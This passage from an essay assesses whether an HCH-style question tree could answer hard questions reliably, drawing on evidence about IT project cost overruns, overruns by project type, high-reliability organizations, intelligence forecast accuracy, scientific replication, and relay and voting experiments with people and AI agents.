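The extreme cases are the paper's main subject. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that ratios above 2 follow a power law, in which the number of projects falls by the same factor each time the cost ratio doubles. Their fit implies the following share of the projects in this tail that cost more than *x* times their estimates:

(x / 2)^−1.3

Setting *x* to 4 gives 41 percent. So among projects that cost more than twice the estimate, about 41 percent cost more than four times the estimate, and about 41 percent of those cost more than eight times. Extreme values become rare much faster in a normal distribution. If cost ratios were normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in 23 million of the projects that cost more than twice the estimate would exceed four times.

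The tail exponent is 1.3, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. (The paper uses a convention that makes every exponent larger by one, so there it appears as 2.3.) If we sort the projects into bands by cost ratio, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on, each band has fewer projects than the band below it, but they cost twice as much relative to their estimates. The average is finite only if the number of projects falls fast enough to outweigh the rising cost ratios, which requires an exponent above 1.

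| Tail exponent | Share of projects above any ratio that also exceed twice that ratio | Contribution of each band to the average, relative to the band below | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 81% | Finite |
| 1.0 | 50% | 100% | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 57% | 115% | Infinite |

With an exponent of 1.3, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total, but at 1 or below they never shrink, so the sum has no limit. An average calculated from real projects would still be finite in that case, but it would tend to keep rising as more projects were added, because eventually one would be large enough to outweigh the rest.

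With the fitted exponent of 1.3, projects in the tail cost an average of 8.7 times their estimates. If the other 89 percent of projects came in on budget on average, the mean for all projects would be 1.8 times the estimate, which matches the data. About half of that mean comes from the 11 percent of projects in the tail. The tail's effect on the mean also helps explain why studies of software overruns disagree. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list a mean overrun of 67 percent for one of the three surveys with an overrun of about a third, and the lower figure is probably that survey's median.

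Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the average overrun of IT projects does not exist. They base this on the exponent of the tail, which falls below 1 when they fit only projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. This evidence is weak, because only around a hundred projects lie that far out, and whether an average exists depends on the tail beyond any cut-off, where there are hardly any data. Real overruns also have a ceiling, because project owners eventually run out of money or patience. There is good evidence for the more modest finding that extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a manager who has never seen one shouldn't conclude that they don't happen.

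### One fault and the parts that depend on it

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from dependencies between the parts of a system. If one component goes wrong and many others rely on it, engineers have to rework all of them. The idea resembles a standard model of forest fires, in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps connect to it.

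They tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components, each of which should cost one unit. In each run, 148 components had no connections through which an overrun could spread, 150 had between one and five each, one had 25 and one had 75. The program picked a component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. It then added the same overrun to every component connected to that one, then to the components connected to those, until there were no more connected components to add it to.

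Suppose the initial overrun is 140 units, the middle of the range. If it occurs in an isolated component, the project costs 440 units instead of 300, an overrun of 47 percent. If it occurs in the component with 75 connections, it adds 140 units to each of at least 76 components, and the project costs more than 36 times its estimate. After 5,000 runs, the largest simulated overruns were consistent with a power law whose tail exponent was 1.5, fairly close to the 1.3 in the real data.

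The simulation shows that dependencies *can* produce a fat tail, but it is much weaker evidence that they did so in real projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues built in two highly connected components and assumed that overruns spread at full strength, though they acknowledge that they had no data on how much overruns really spread. They took the upper limit of 280 from the worst overrun of a whole project and applied it to single components, so the average initial fault costs 140 times what the component should. As a result, the simulated power law starts at 28.7 times the estimate, whereas the one in the real data starts at 2. The statistical test also came fairly close to rejecting the power law for the simulated data (p = 0.07).

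Still, the mechanism is plausible, and *Double Whammy* includes a case that shows how problems can spread through an interface. In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss decided to replace a patchwork of old systems with a single one. During the work, its key customer, Walmart, required the old systems to connect with Walmart's own supply chain software, which complicated the project. When the new system went live in the United States in 2008, three distribution centres stopped working for a week. Analysts had expected the project to cost $5 million before consulting fees, but the company reported a $192.5 million hit to its quarterly results, most of which a measure of project cost alone would miss.

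A pure question tree has some protection against faults that spread between branches. Each answer goes only to the person who asked for it, so a mistake about one server can mislead the people above but not 75 neighbours. But some answers in HCH would be as well connected as the worst component in the simulation. If Ruth begins by asking what approach to take, the reply shapes every question that follows. Ruth's misconceptions would affect even more of the tree, since every copy of her has them.

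Flyvbjerg and colleagues also propose, as a remedy, giving closer ties to teams whose components depend on each other, so that the teams can work out the interface together. This would be hard to do in HCH, where the copy who handles servers and the copy who handles routers can reach each other only through the Ruth above them, and she has to notice that they need to talk.

### Large public IT projects

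Most of the projects in the 2022 study were small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average initial budget of $130 million and an average length of 35 months. Their data came from US federal departments, government auditors and project documents. The two samples may well overlap, because both studies used data from information requests to the US government.

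The typical public project had no cost overrun and finished 24 percent late. But 18 percent of the projects ran more than 25 percent over budget, whereas Budzier and Flyvbjerg would expect less than 1 percent under a normal distribution. The projects that went over by that much had a median cost overrun of 130 percent and a median delay of 41 percent.

The zero overrun and 24 percent delay reported for the typical project apply only to what Budzier and Flyvbjerg call normal projects. By their estimate, a new project has only a 31 percent chance of being one. About half of the projects had "starved" over the previous four years, with budget cuts that averaged 75 percent. A project cut that much will come in far below its original budget, but it probably won't deliver what its owners first wanted. The published shares of normal, starved and overrunning projects add up to 110 percent, so the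 groups must overlap or cover different periods.

The risk also varied with the type of work. About a quarter of standard software projects ran more than 25 percent over budget, compared with 18 percent of custom software projects and 14 percent of infrastructure projects. With standard software, somebody else has already done the programming, but the buyer still has to fit it to the way the organization works, which may be harder. The FBI's Trilogy project similarly delivered computers and networks but never a working case file system.

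### How the failure rate changes with the question

In 2005 Cutter Consortium, a consultancy, published preliminary failure rates by several criteria. The rate was 55 percent when projects were judged by schedule but only 27 percent when they were judged by customer satisfaction, so many projects must have finished late and still pleased their customers. Ambysoft's *IT Project Success Rates* (2007), a survey announced on a programming magazine's mailing list, had 586 respondents. Respondents put the success rate at 62.8 percent for traditional projects and 71.5 percent for projects using agile methods, which build software in short cycles. By contrast, BCS's *A study in project failure* examined 214 European projects from 1998 to 2005 and found that only one in eight met its time, cost and quality criteria.

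| Source | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| BCS | Missing the time, cost or quality criteria | 88% |
| Standish Group, 1994 | Late, over budget, missing features or cancelled | 84% |
| Cutter Consortium | Missing the schedule target | 55% |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Costing more than the estimate | 40% |
| Ambysoft | Not successful, according to respondents (traditional projects) | 37% |
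| Standish Group, 1994 | Cancelled | 31% |
| Cutter Consortium | Falling short on customer satisfaction | 27% |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | Running more than 25% over budget | 18% |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Costing more than twice the estimate | 11% |

Reported overruns also depend on whom researchers ask. *Double Whammy* describes a survey of 412 project managers, who typically reported overruns of around 7 percent. It also describes a survey of finance chiefs, who said that only 35 percent of their IT projects came in on budget and 7 percent on time. In other research, auditors reported that 30–40 percent of projects had escalated, and these projects ran 156 percent over budget on average. Managers have a reason to remember their own projects favorably, and auditors spend much of their time on projects in trouble.

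For HCH, the most relevant row in the table may be customer satisfaction, although even that criterion misses errors the customer hasn't noticed.

The evidence on size is mixed. Standish's large companies had a much lower success rate than its small ones, and in the public-sector data each extra year of duration was associated with 4.2 percentage points more cost risk. The 2022 study found no significant difference in overruns between short and long projects, or in the tails of the overrun distributions between small and large budgets. This may be partly because strict definitions of success make larger projects look worse even when people do each part equally well. If each part has an independent 95 percent chance of being on time, 77 percent of five-part projects will have every part on time, but only 36 percent of twenty-part projects will. Software is useful only when all the parts it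 needs are working, though, so the difference isn't entirely an artefact of the definition.

Sound figures for recent projects are scarce. The records in the 2022 study end in 2014, before AI systems could write much useful code. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite newer official data showing that only 35 percent of the US Department of Defense's IT projects were within budget in fiscal year 2020. *Comparative research on IT project failure rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) describes a move away from the "iron triangle", the usual targets for project management, towards strategic value. Strategic value is closer to what someone would want from HCH, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a budget.

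## Which problems organizations solve reliably

The average cost overrun covers projects with very different records. Organizations build solar farms close to budget, while nuclear waste storage costs more than three times the estimate. A question tree might do well on the kinds of work that organizations already do reliably, even if large projects as a whole have a poor record, so it matters what those kinds of work have in common.

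### Overruns by type of project

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner sorted their database into 25 types of project. Average cost overruns ranged from 1 percent for solar power to 238 percent for nuclear waste storage, according to Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*. The table lists 16 of these types. Its figures come from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), which closely matches the book on overruns and also gives the share of projects that kept to budget.

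| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | On budget or below | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |
| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 412 | 14% | 45% | 6% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Thermal power | 189 | 18% | 44% | 13% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 51% | 16% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
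| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |

IT projects kept to budget about as often as solar farms, but their average overrun was 73 percent. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail*, quotes the book's explanation that IT projects at least 50 percent over budget had an average overrun of 447 percent. These were 18 percent of IT projects, so the rest must have averaged about 9 percent under budget. Nuclear plants at least 50 percent over budget had an average overrun of 204 percent. By the same calculation, the other plants averaged about 17 percent over. The high average for IT therefore comes entirely from its worst projects,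 while nuclear plants nearly always run over budget.

Some of these rows contain very few projects. None of the 41 solar farms overran by more than 50 percent, but if the true rate of such overruns were 7 percent, a sample of 41 would still contain none about one time in twenty. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) pools waste stores with other nuclear projects, whose cost risk looked similar up to an overrun of 300 percent. Dams are much more common, but their typical overrun still depends on the measure used. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) puts the mean overrun of hydroelectric dams at 96 percent and the median at 32 percent.

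A Boston University team studied 662 energy projects, according to AEA's *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*. The university reports an average overrun of 40 percent for all projects and 102.5 percent for nuclear plants. These figures support the extremes of the ranking, but the middle is less certain. Flyvbjerg and Gardner count fossil-fuel power plants among the few project types without a fat tail, but the Boston team found that these plants' overruns had grown over time, as Air Quality News reports. Project size may also affect the comparison, because the study included power plants of one megawatt or more, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). A solar farm can be as small as one megawatt, while a commercial nuclear reactor is usually hundreds of times larger.

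### Whether repeated modules explain the ranking

Flyvbjerg and Gardner think the safest projects are those built from many copies of the same part. Workers installing solar panels get faster as they go, and if a panel is faulty, they can find out before installing the rest. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has a huge number of custom parts that must all work together, and it produces nothing until it is finished. Its builders therefore get few chances to experiment, and many have never built one before.

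Designers can also build repetition into something that looks unique. According to a passage Friedemann quotes from the book, the architect of the Empire State Building kept its floors as similar as possible, so the crews in effect put up 102 one-storey buildings. The building cost $41 million, against an estimate of $50 million.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tested the explanation on 11,011 projects of 23 types. They call something a "modular native" if it is designed to be built from standard blocks, a group which they say includes solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines. These projects ran 12 percent over budget on average, compared with 54 percent for the others. About 8 percent of them ran more than 50 percent over, compared with 19 percent of the others.

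The test is much weaker than these numbers make it look. The researchers acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so they chose the four types by judgement. Those four types also have the four lowest average overruns in the paper's table. Any label applied to them would produce a large gap, even if the label had nothing to do with why their overruns were low.

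The comparison between modular and other projects depends heavily on how project types are labelled. In the 2026 data, pipelines ran 14 percent over budget on average and roads 15 percent, and about 10 percent of each ran more than 50 percent over. Yet pipelines are classed as modular natives and roads are not, and pipelines make up 71 percent of the projects in that favoured group. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's 2023 book listed five project types as safe because they were modular, including roads and fossil-fuel plants but not pipelines.

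Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that the other 19 types have "infinite" risk, because their combined tail is so fat that the average may not exist. But more than half of the projects in that group are IT projects, and *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reports that IT is the only one of 23 types whose own tail is that fat. The fattest tail eventually dominates a mix of distributions, so the group's result may mostly reflect IT projects and be weak evidence about bridges or railways. Without IT, the group's average overrun falls from 54 to about 33 percent.

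Falling panel prices are another possible explanation for the good record of solar farms. If prices fall between approval and purchase, a farm can stay within budget even if its planners were too optimistic about everything else. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that panels became about 90 percent cheaper in a decade. They attribute the drop to learning, with costs falling 20 percent each time production doubles, which happens roughly every three years. But ten years at that rate would cut costs by only about half, so something else must have contributed.

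Simple projects may also leave less room for error or deceit in the estimate. In Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg says the root causes of failure in every type of project are optimism and deliberate underestimation. It is harder to understate the price of a wind turbine, which a buyer can look up, than the price of a reactor nobody has built. Owners also have fewer reasons to revise the design of a standard product, and revisions often add to the cost.

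Modularity probably helps, but the solar example supports HCH less than it seems to. A module is a part whose elements depend heavily on each other and only weakly on the rest of the system. If Ruth, the network engineer at the top of the question tree, can separate servers from routers, her questions are modules. But a solar farm also repeats one module thousands of times, while Ruth's questions about servers, routers and their interaction are three different tasks.

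Software is closer to Ruth's case. Programmers routinely divide a program into modules, most of which do different things, yet IT has the fattest tail of any project type. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* suggests custom work and hasty decisions as causes, along with older explanations such as unclear goals, but its data can't establish any of them. Repetition would occur mostly at the bottom of Ruth's tree, where thousands of copies might each check one log line.

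### Repetition without learning

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found no sustained improvement in Olympic cost overruns between 1960 and 2024, despite the chance to learn from staging much the same events every four years. They blame the way the Games are organized. The International Olympic Committee sets the rules and owns the brand, but a new committee in a new city delivers each Games and then disbands. Organizers have made many practical improvements, but these have not added up to a better overall approach. Some practical lessons also get lost. Atlanta's transport system broke down during the 1996 Games, and Rio de Janeiro had similar trouble 20 years later.

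A programme to share knowledge between Olympic hosts began informally with the Sydney Games in 2000 and became official in 2003. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, cost overruns fell until 2008 and then rose again, and the programme failed to reduce them. The study also attributes overruns to the opening date and list of events being practically fixed. When something goes wrong, organizers can't delay or cut back, so they have to spend more.

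Dams are another example. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* found that their cost and schedule overruns had stayed constant for 60 years. An exception is the Hoover Dam, which opened in 1936 under budget and ahead of schedule. Its manager, Frank Crowe, had spent years building dams across the western United States with a team that followed him from one to the next. This is a single success chosen for its fame, but it fits the Olympic evidence. Repetition seems to help when the people who learned from one attempt also work on the next.

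HCH resembles the Olympics in this respect. Each copy of Ruth starts with what Ruth knew at the outset and is gone after answering. If one copy spends an hour discovering that a certain kind of log entry is harmless, the next copy with the same problem will have to rediscover this unless somebody wrote it down where she would look. Iterated amplification, the training method that borrows from HCH, has an advantage because the model keeps what it learns from one round to the next.

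### Hazardous work with few accidents

Some organizations have to avoid disaster every day for decades, which is more demanding than predicting their costs. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how they do it. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

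An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and weapons. Many of the sailors are very young, and most leave after a few years. Rochlin and his colleagues attributed the good safety record partly to constant training and detailed procedures, which let newcomers take over jobs quickly. They also found a lot of deliberate overlap. Several people monitor the same landing and talk almost continuously over shared channels, and even a junior sailor who notices a danger can stop the operation.

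The Berkeley group saw something similar in air traffic control. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that when traffic got heavy, controllers gathered around a busy colleague's screen to watch for dangers.

This work is partly encouraging for HCH because it shows that an organization can replace its members often and still perform reliably if it writes down its procedures and trains people well. The overlap between members' work is harder to reproduce. Ruth can send the same question to five copies of herself and compare their answers, but no copy can look at another's work and notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

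The Berkeley researchers chose organizations for their unusual safety, so it's hard to tell whether overlapping checks made these organizations safe or whether dangerous ones have such checks too.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will inevitably have occasional serious accidents, however well people run them. In these systems, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity), and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, since each adds more parts that can interact.

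His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they misled people who were following their training.

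Construction has such accidents too. When Denmark built a bridge and a rail tunnel across the Great Belt strait, the legs of a dredger working for the bridge builders left deep holes in the seabed. One hole was on the tunnel's route, and neither team saw the danger, according to a passage Friedemann quotes from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book. The tunnel flooded and ended up 120 percent over budget. Each team had a sensible job, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the dredger could endanger the tunnel.

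A defender of Perrow can accept the good record of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A carrier's crew can usually stop flying, and controllers can hold planes on the ground or make them circle, so both can slow down when they get confused. HCH has even more slack, since nothing forces the person at the top to act before the answers come back, but slack only helps if somebody notices that something is wrong.

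Long safe periods are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Thirty years without a catastrophe does not rule out a true rate of one every ten years, because an organization with that rate would have a clean run that long about 5 percent of the time. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of false alarms and near misses in the history of its nuclear forces, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis.

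Commercial aviation has a much larger sample. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. Chance can't explain this record. Crews have flown similar routes in similar planes millions of times, and investigators publish the causes of accidents so that other airlines can correct the same faults.

The industry is less reliable when it does something new. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and the original pilots' manuals didn't describe it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. One part of the organization didn't pass on what it knew about the design to people who needed it. Such a failure would be a serious danger in a question tree, where almost every question could require a new design.

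### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

The closest match to HCH is an organization that produces answers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that one such organization, a strategic intelligence unit, wrote between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they judged it very unlikely (1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts later determined whether each event had happened.

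The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Someone who always gave the more common answer would have been right in only about 60 percent of cases, because the variance of the outcomes was 0.24, which implies that the events happened either about 40 or about 60 percent of the time.

Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The unit scored 0.074. Its forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

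Ambiguity is the main reason for caution. The main analysis left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because experts could not clearly determine their outcomes, and the roughly 16 percent of all forecasts that used words such as "could" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes added back the ambiguous cases with partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead added the vague forecasts as 50 percent guesses, it rose to 0.097. These scores are still good, but someone who has to act on an answer may be worse off with a vague one that nobody can score than with a wrong one.

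The questions may have been easy, but accuracy was only somewhat lower for the harder ones and still high. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the forecasts would give the higher probability to the one that happened about 97 percent of the time for easier questions and 91 percent for harder ones. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found good accuracy among 2,013 forecasts that used terms such as "likely", and no support for the idea that this was mainly because the topics were easy. The other 1,609 forecasts could not be scored in the same way.

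This unit may also be better than most, since it scores its forecasts and uses numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes note that both practices are rare in intelligence organizations.

It is also unclear how much division of labour contributed. Senior analysts produced 68 percent of the forecasts and did better than junior ones, so much of the accuracy may have come from individuals who had followed a region for years. HCH can use experts, but it can't give a copy years of experience that the original person lacks. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock 2015) reports that in a separate forecasting tournament, training in probability and work in collaborative teams both predicted accuracy. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, which is closer to a conversation than to a set of isolated workspaces.

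### How often published findings hold up

Science is a much larger organized effort to answer questions, and researchers have tested its answers by repeating published studies. In the best-known test, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. While 97 percent of the original studies reported a statistically significant result, only 36 percent of the replications did, and the replications found effects about half as large on average.

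Other projects have found higher and lower rates. A 2018 project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with much larger samples, and 13 held up. In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported that between 15 and 45 percent of the several dozen biomedical experiments it repeated had held up, depending on the criterion. In 2026, a large American programme called SCORE reported that findings from about half of the 164 social and behavioural science papers it tested had held up.

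A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong. The second team may have changed something that mattered, or had bad luck. But bad luck can't explain replication rates this low, because most of these projects used samples large enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported.

Selection by journals, another case of survivorship bias, explains a good part of the problem. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 percent of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones, which gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If journals publish only positive results, 36 percent of the published findings are false, even if nobody cheated. If the experiments are small and detect only 40 percent of the true ideas, more than half of the published findings are false.

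HCH could also suffer from survivorship bias. If Ruth asks a thousand copies of herself for a promising explanation and looks only at those who found one, she will see wrong explanations that look promising by chance along with the real discoveries. She could avoid this mistake by asking how many explanations the copies tried. Some fields now do something similar by requiring researchers to register their studies in advance.

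The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50. None of the published papers described any of the 193 in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. The papers had gone through expert review, and their authors wanted other scientists to use them. HCH relies on written messages to convey understanding, and these professionals, who had months to write, left out details their readers needed. Follow-up questions would help, as they did for the cancer team, but only if the person answering still remembers the missing details.

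### Which features go with reliability

The table compares some of these kinds of work on features that might explain their track records. The entries are rough judgements, except for the figures in the last column.

| Work | Similar task repeated | Feedback | Interfaces settled in advance | Can others check the result? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | Yes | Fast | Yes | Yes | 1% over budget |
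| Airline flights | Yes | Fast | Yes | Yes | One fatal accident in 5.8 million flights |
| Intelligence forecasts | Partly | Slow | Few needed | Yes, after the event | 94% on the right side |
| Software projects | Rarely | Fast for code, slow for usefulness | Often not | Partly | 59% within budget, with extreme failures |
| Published experiments | Partly | Slow | Partly | Yes, but few people do | About half or fewer hold up in most projects |
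| Dams | Partly | Slow | Rarely | Yes | 71% over budget |
| Olympic Games | Yes, by new organizers | Every few years | Partly | Yes | 159% over budget |

Seven chosen cases can't show what makes organizations reliable, particularly when the last column contains such different measures, but they can rule out some simple answers. Repetition doesn't guarantee reliability, because the Olympics repeat and are still unreliable. Fast feedback isn't necessary, because the intelligence unit did well on questions that took months to resolve. Having a checkable result can't explain the differences either, because almost everything in the table has one. It seems to matter more whether anyone checks the result, and whether they do it before the next piece of work depends on it.

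Settled interfaces seem to best explain why organizations solve some problems reliably, though the evidence for even this explanation is thin. Engineers standardized the connections between solar panels long ago, and pilots and air traffic controllers use standard phrases. In software and large dam projects, by contrast, people often discover during the work what one part needs from another. The Great Belt flood and the 737 MAX crashes both involved information that one group had and another needed. Repetition may help partly because people who do the same job many times gradually learn what they need to tell each other.

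If HCH were given a novel question, the work at the top of the tree would lack most of these features. If Ruth asks how to defend a kind of network that has never existed, no one has divided that question before, so she has to invent the interfaces as she goes. Her feedback is mostly other copies' opinions, and if the answer is wrong, she may find out only when somebody attacks the network. The work at the bottom looks more like what organizations do well, since copies may examine millions of similar log lines and Ruth can test them on lines whose status she already knows.

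Ruth could bring some of these features further up the tree by writing standard formats for common kinds of subquestion, or by mixing in questions with known answers and scoring the responses. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts were consistently underconfident, and that making the forecasts more extreme cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. That correction required a record of more than a thousand outcomes. Ruth would have no such record for questions about the design of a new institution or the long-term effects of a new technology, so a bias that all her copies shared could go uncorrected for as long as the tree ran.

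## Direct tests with people and with AI agents

An HCH tree lacks the conversation and most of the shared context that people in a company rely on. Experiments have imposed similar limits, first on people and more recently on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before their next step.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

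From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Ten minutes later a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check.

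That December, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, working about 47 hours in total and solving four of the problems. The later write-up by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans gives totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours, but the same four solutions.

Many of the relays stopped too early to count as failures, so this result doesn't establish a success rate of 10 percent. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20–90 minutes per problem. The average problem got about 70 minutes of relay work, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns.

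The extra time a relay needs is just as hard to estimate. Dividing 47 hours by four solutions gives nearly 12 hours each, or 8 to 35 times what one person would need, but the 47 hours include all the time spent on unfinished problems. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems like these, and noted that they had not compared the two rigorously.

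The details of the failures are more informative than the failure rate. The longest relay took 41 players and almost seven hours of work and never reached the answer, probably in part because of one wrong line of code. Each player had ten minutes, which was barely enough to read the program, let alone search it for mistakes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, so ten minutes could be enough for a well-chosen piece of the work.

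Ought called the experiment exploratory and warned against drawing conclusions about decomposition from it. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so a relay might have failed simply because its participants lacked the skill. Participants also needed several attempts to learn to use their turn to make things easier for the next person.

Unlike in HCH, every player in the relay could see the original problem and all the notes. Ought also tested question trees in seven one-hour sessions with 7–10 people each, using software called Mosaic. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person 5–10 minutes, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to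 answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, but thought the tests had probably not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

A sixfold or twentyfold overhead would matter little for HCH. A more serious limitation is that one person could do any of these tasks alone in an hour and a half or less, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a tree can answer questions too hard for its members.

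### When voting helps

The 41-player relay may have failed because of a single line, and longer jobs have more chances for such a mistake. If a job has 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only 37 percent.

Voting makes errors much rarer and only triples the work. Suppose three people do each step separately and the majority answer wins. A step then goes wrong only if at least two of the three make a mistake, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The chance that all 100 steps are right rises to 97 percent.

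This works because the second and third person rarely make a mistake on the same step as the first. Copies of Ruth, the network engineer at the top of the question tree, would often make mistakes on the same steps because they share her blind spots. In the table, each copy is still wrong on 1 percent of steps, but all the copies make some of those errors on the same steps.

| Share of errors that all copies make together | One copy per step | Three votes per step | Unlimited votes per step |
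|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

When half the errors are shared, Ruth gains almost no accuracy from adding votes beyond three, however many she adds. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy has a 40 percent chance of being right and all the wrong ones give the same answer, a majority of three is right only 35 percent of the time.

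### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of voting so far is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six discs.

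Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh agent. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. For every move, the system sampled answers from a small, cheap model until one answer had three more votes than any other. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

Their formula shows why so few votes were enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is then

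(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^−s

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a million-step job has practically no chance of success when the winning answer at each step needs a lead of only one vote. The chance rises to 35 percent with a required lead of two votes and to 99.9 percent with three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs remain feasible.

Shared errors appeared even in this uniform task. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because an agent that rambles has often become confused. They suggest that rewording the question between votes might also help, and Ruth could do this too.

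Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of moves and calculated the lead they would need before they ran the full puzzle. Although a single striking success would normally be suspect as a selected example, this one matched a prediction, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Still, the agents were given the strategy in their instructions, so they did not have to work out how to divide the puzzle. The steps were obvious, and each agent could see all it needed to know about the work so far from the position of the discs. Meyerson and colleagues make the same point, distinguishing between carrying out a plan and having the insight to find one. They report promising early trials in which agents chose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, though schools already teach a procedure for that. For them, the central question is whether there are important problems that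 nobody can feasibly decompose this way.

So the experiment is strong evidence that unreliable workers need not limit the size of a tree, provided that their errors are mostly independent and somebody has already found the right way to split the task, which is usually the part Ruth has trouble with.

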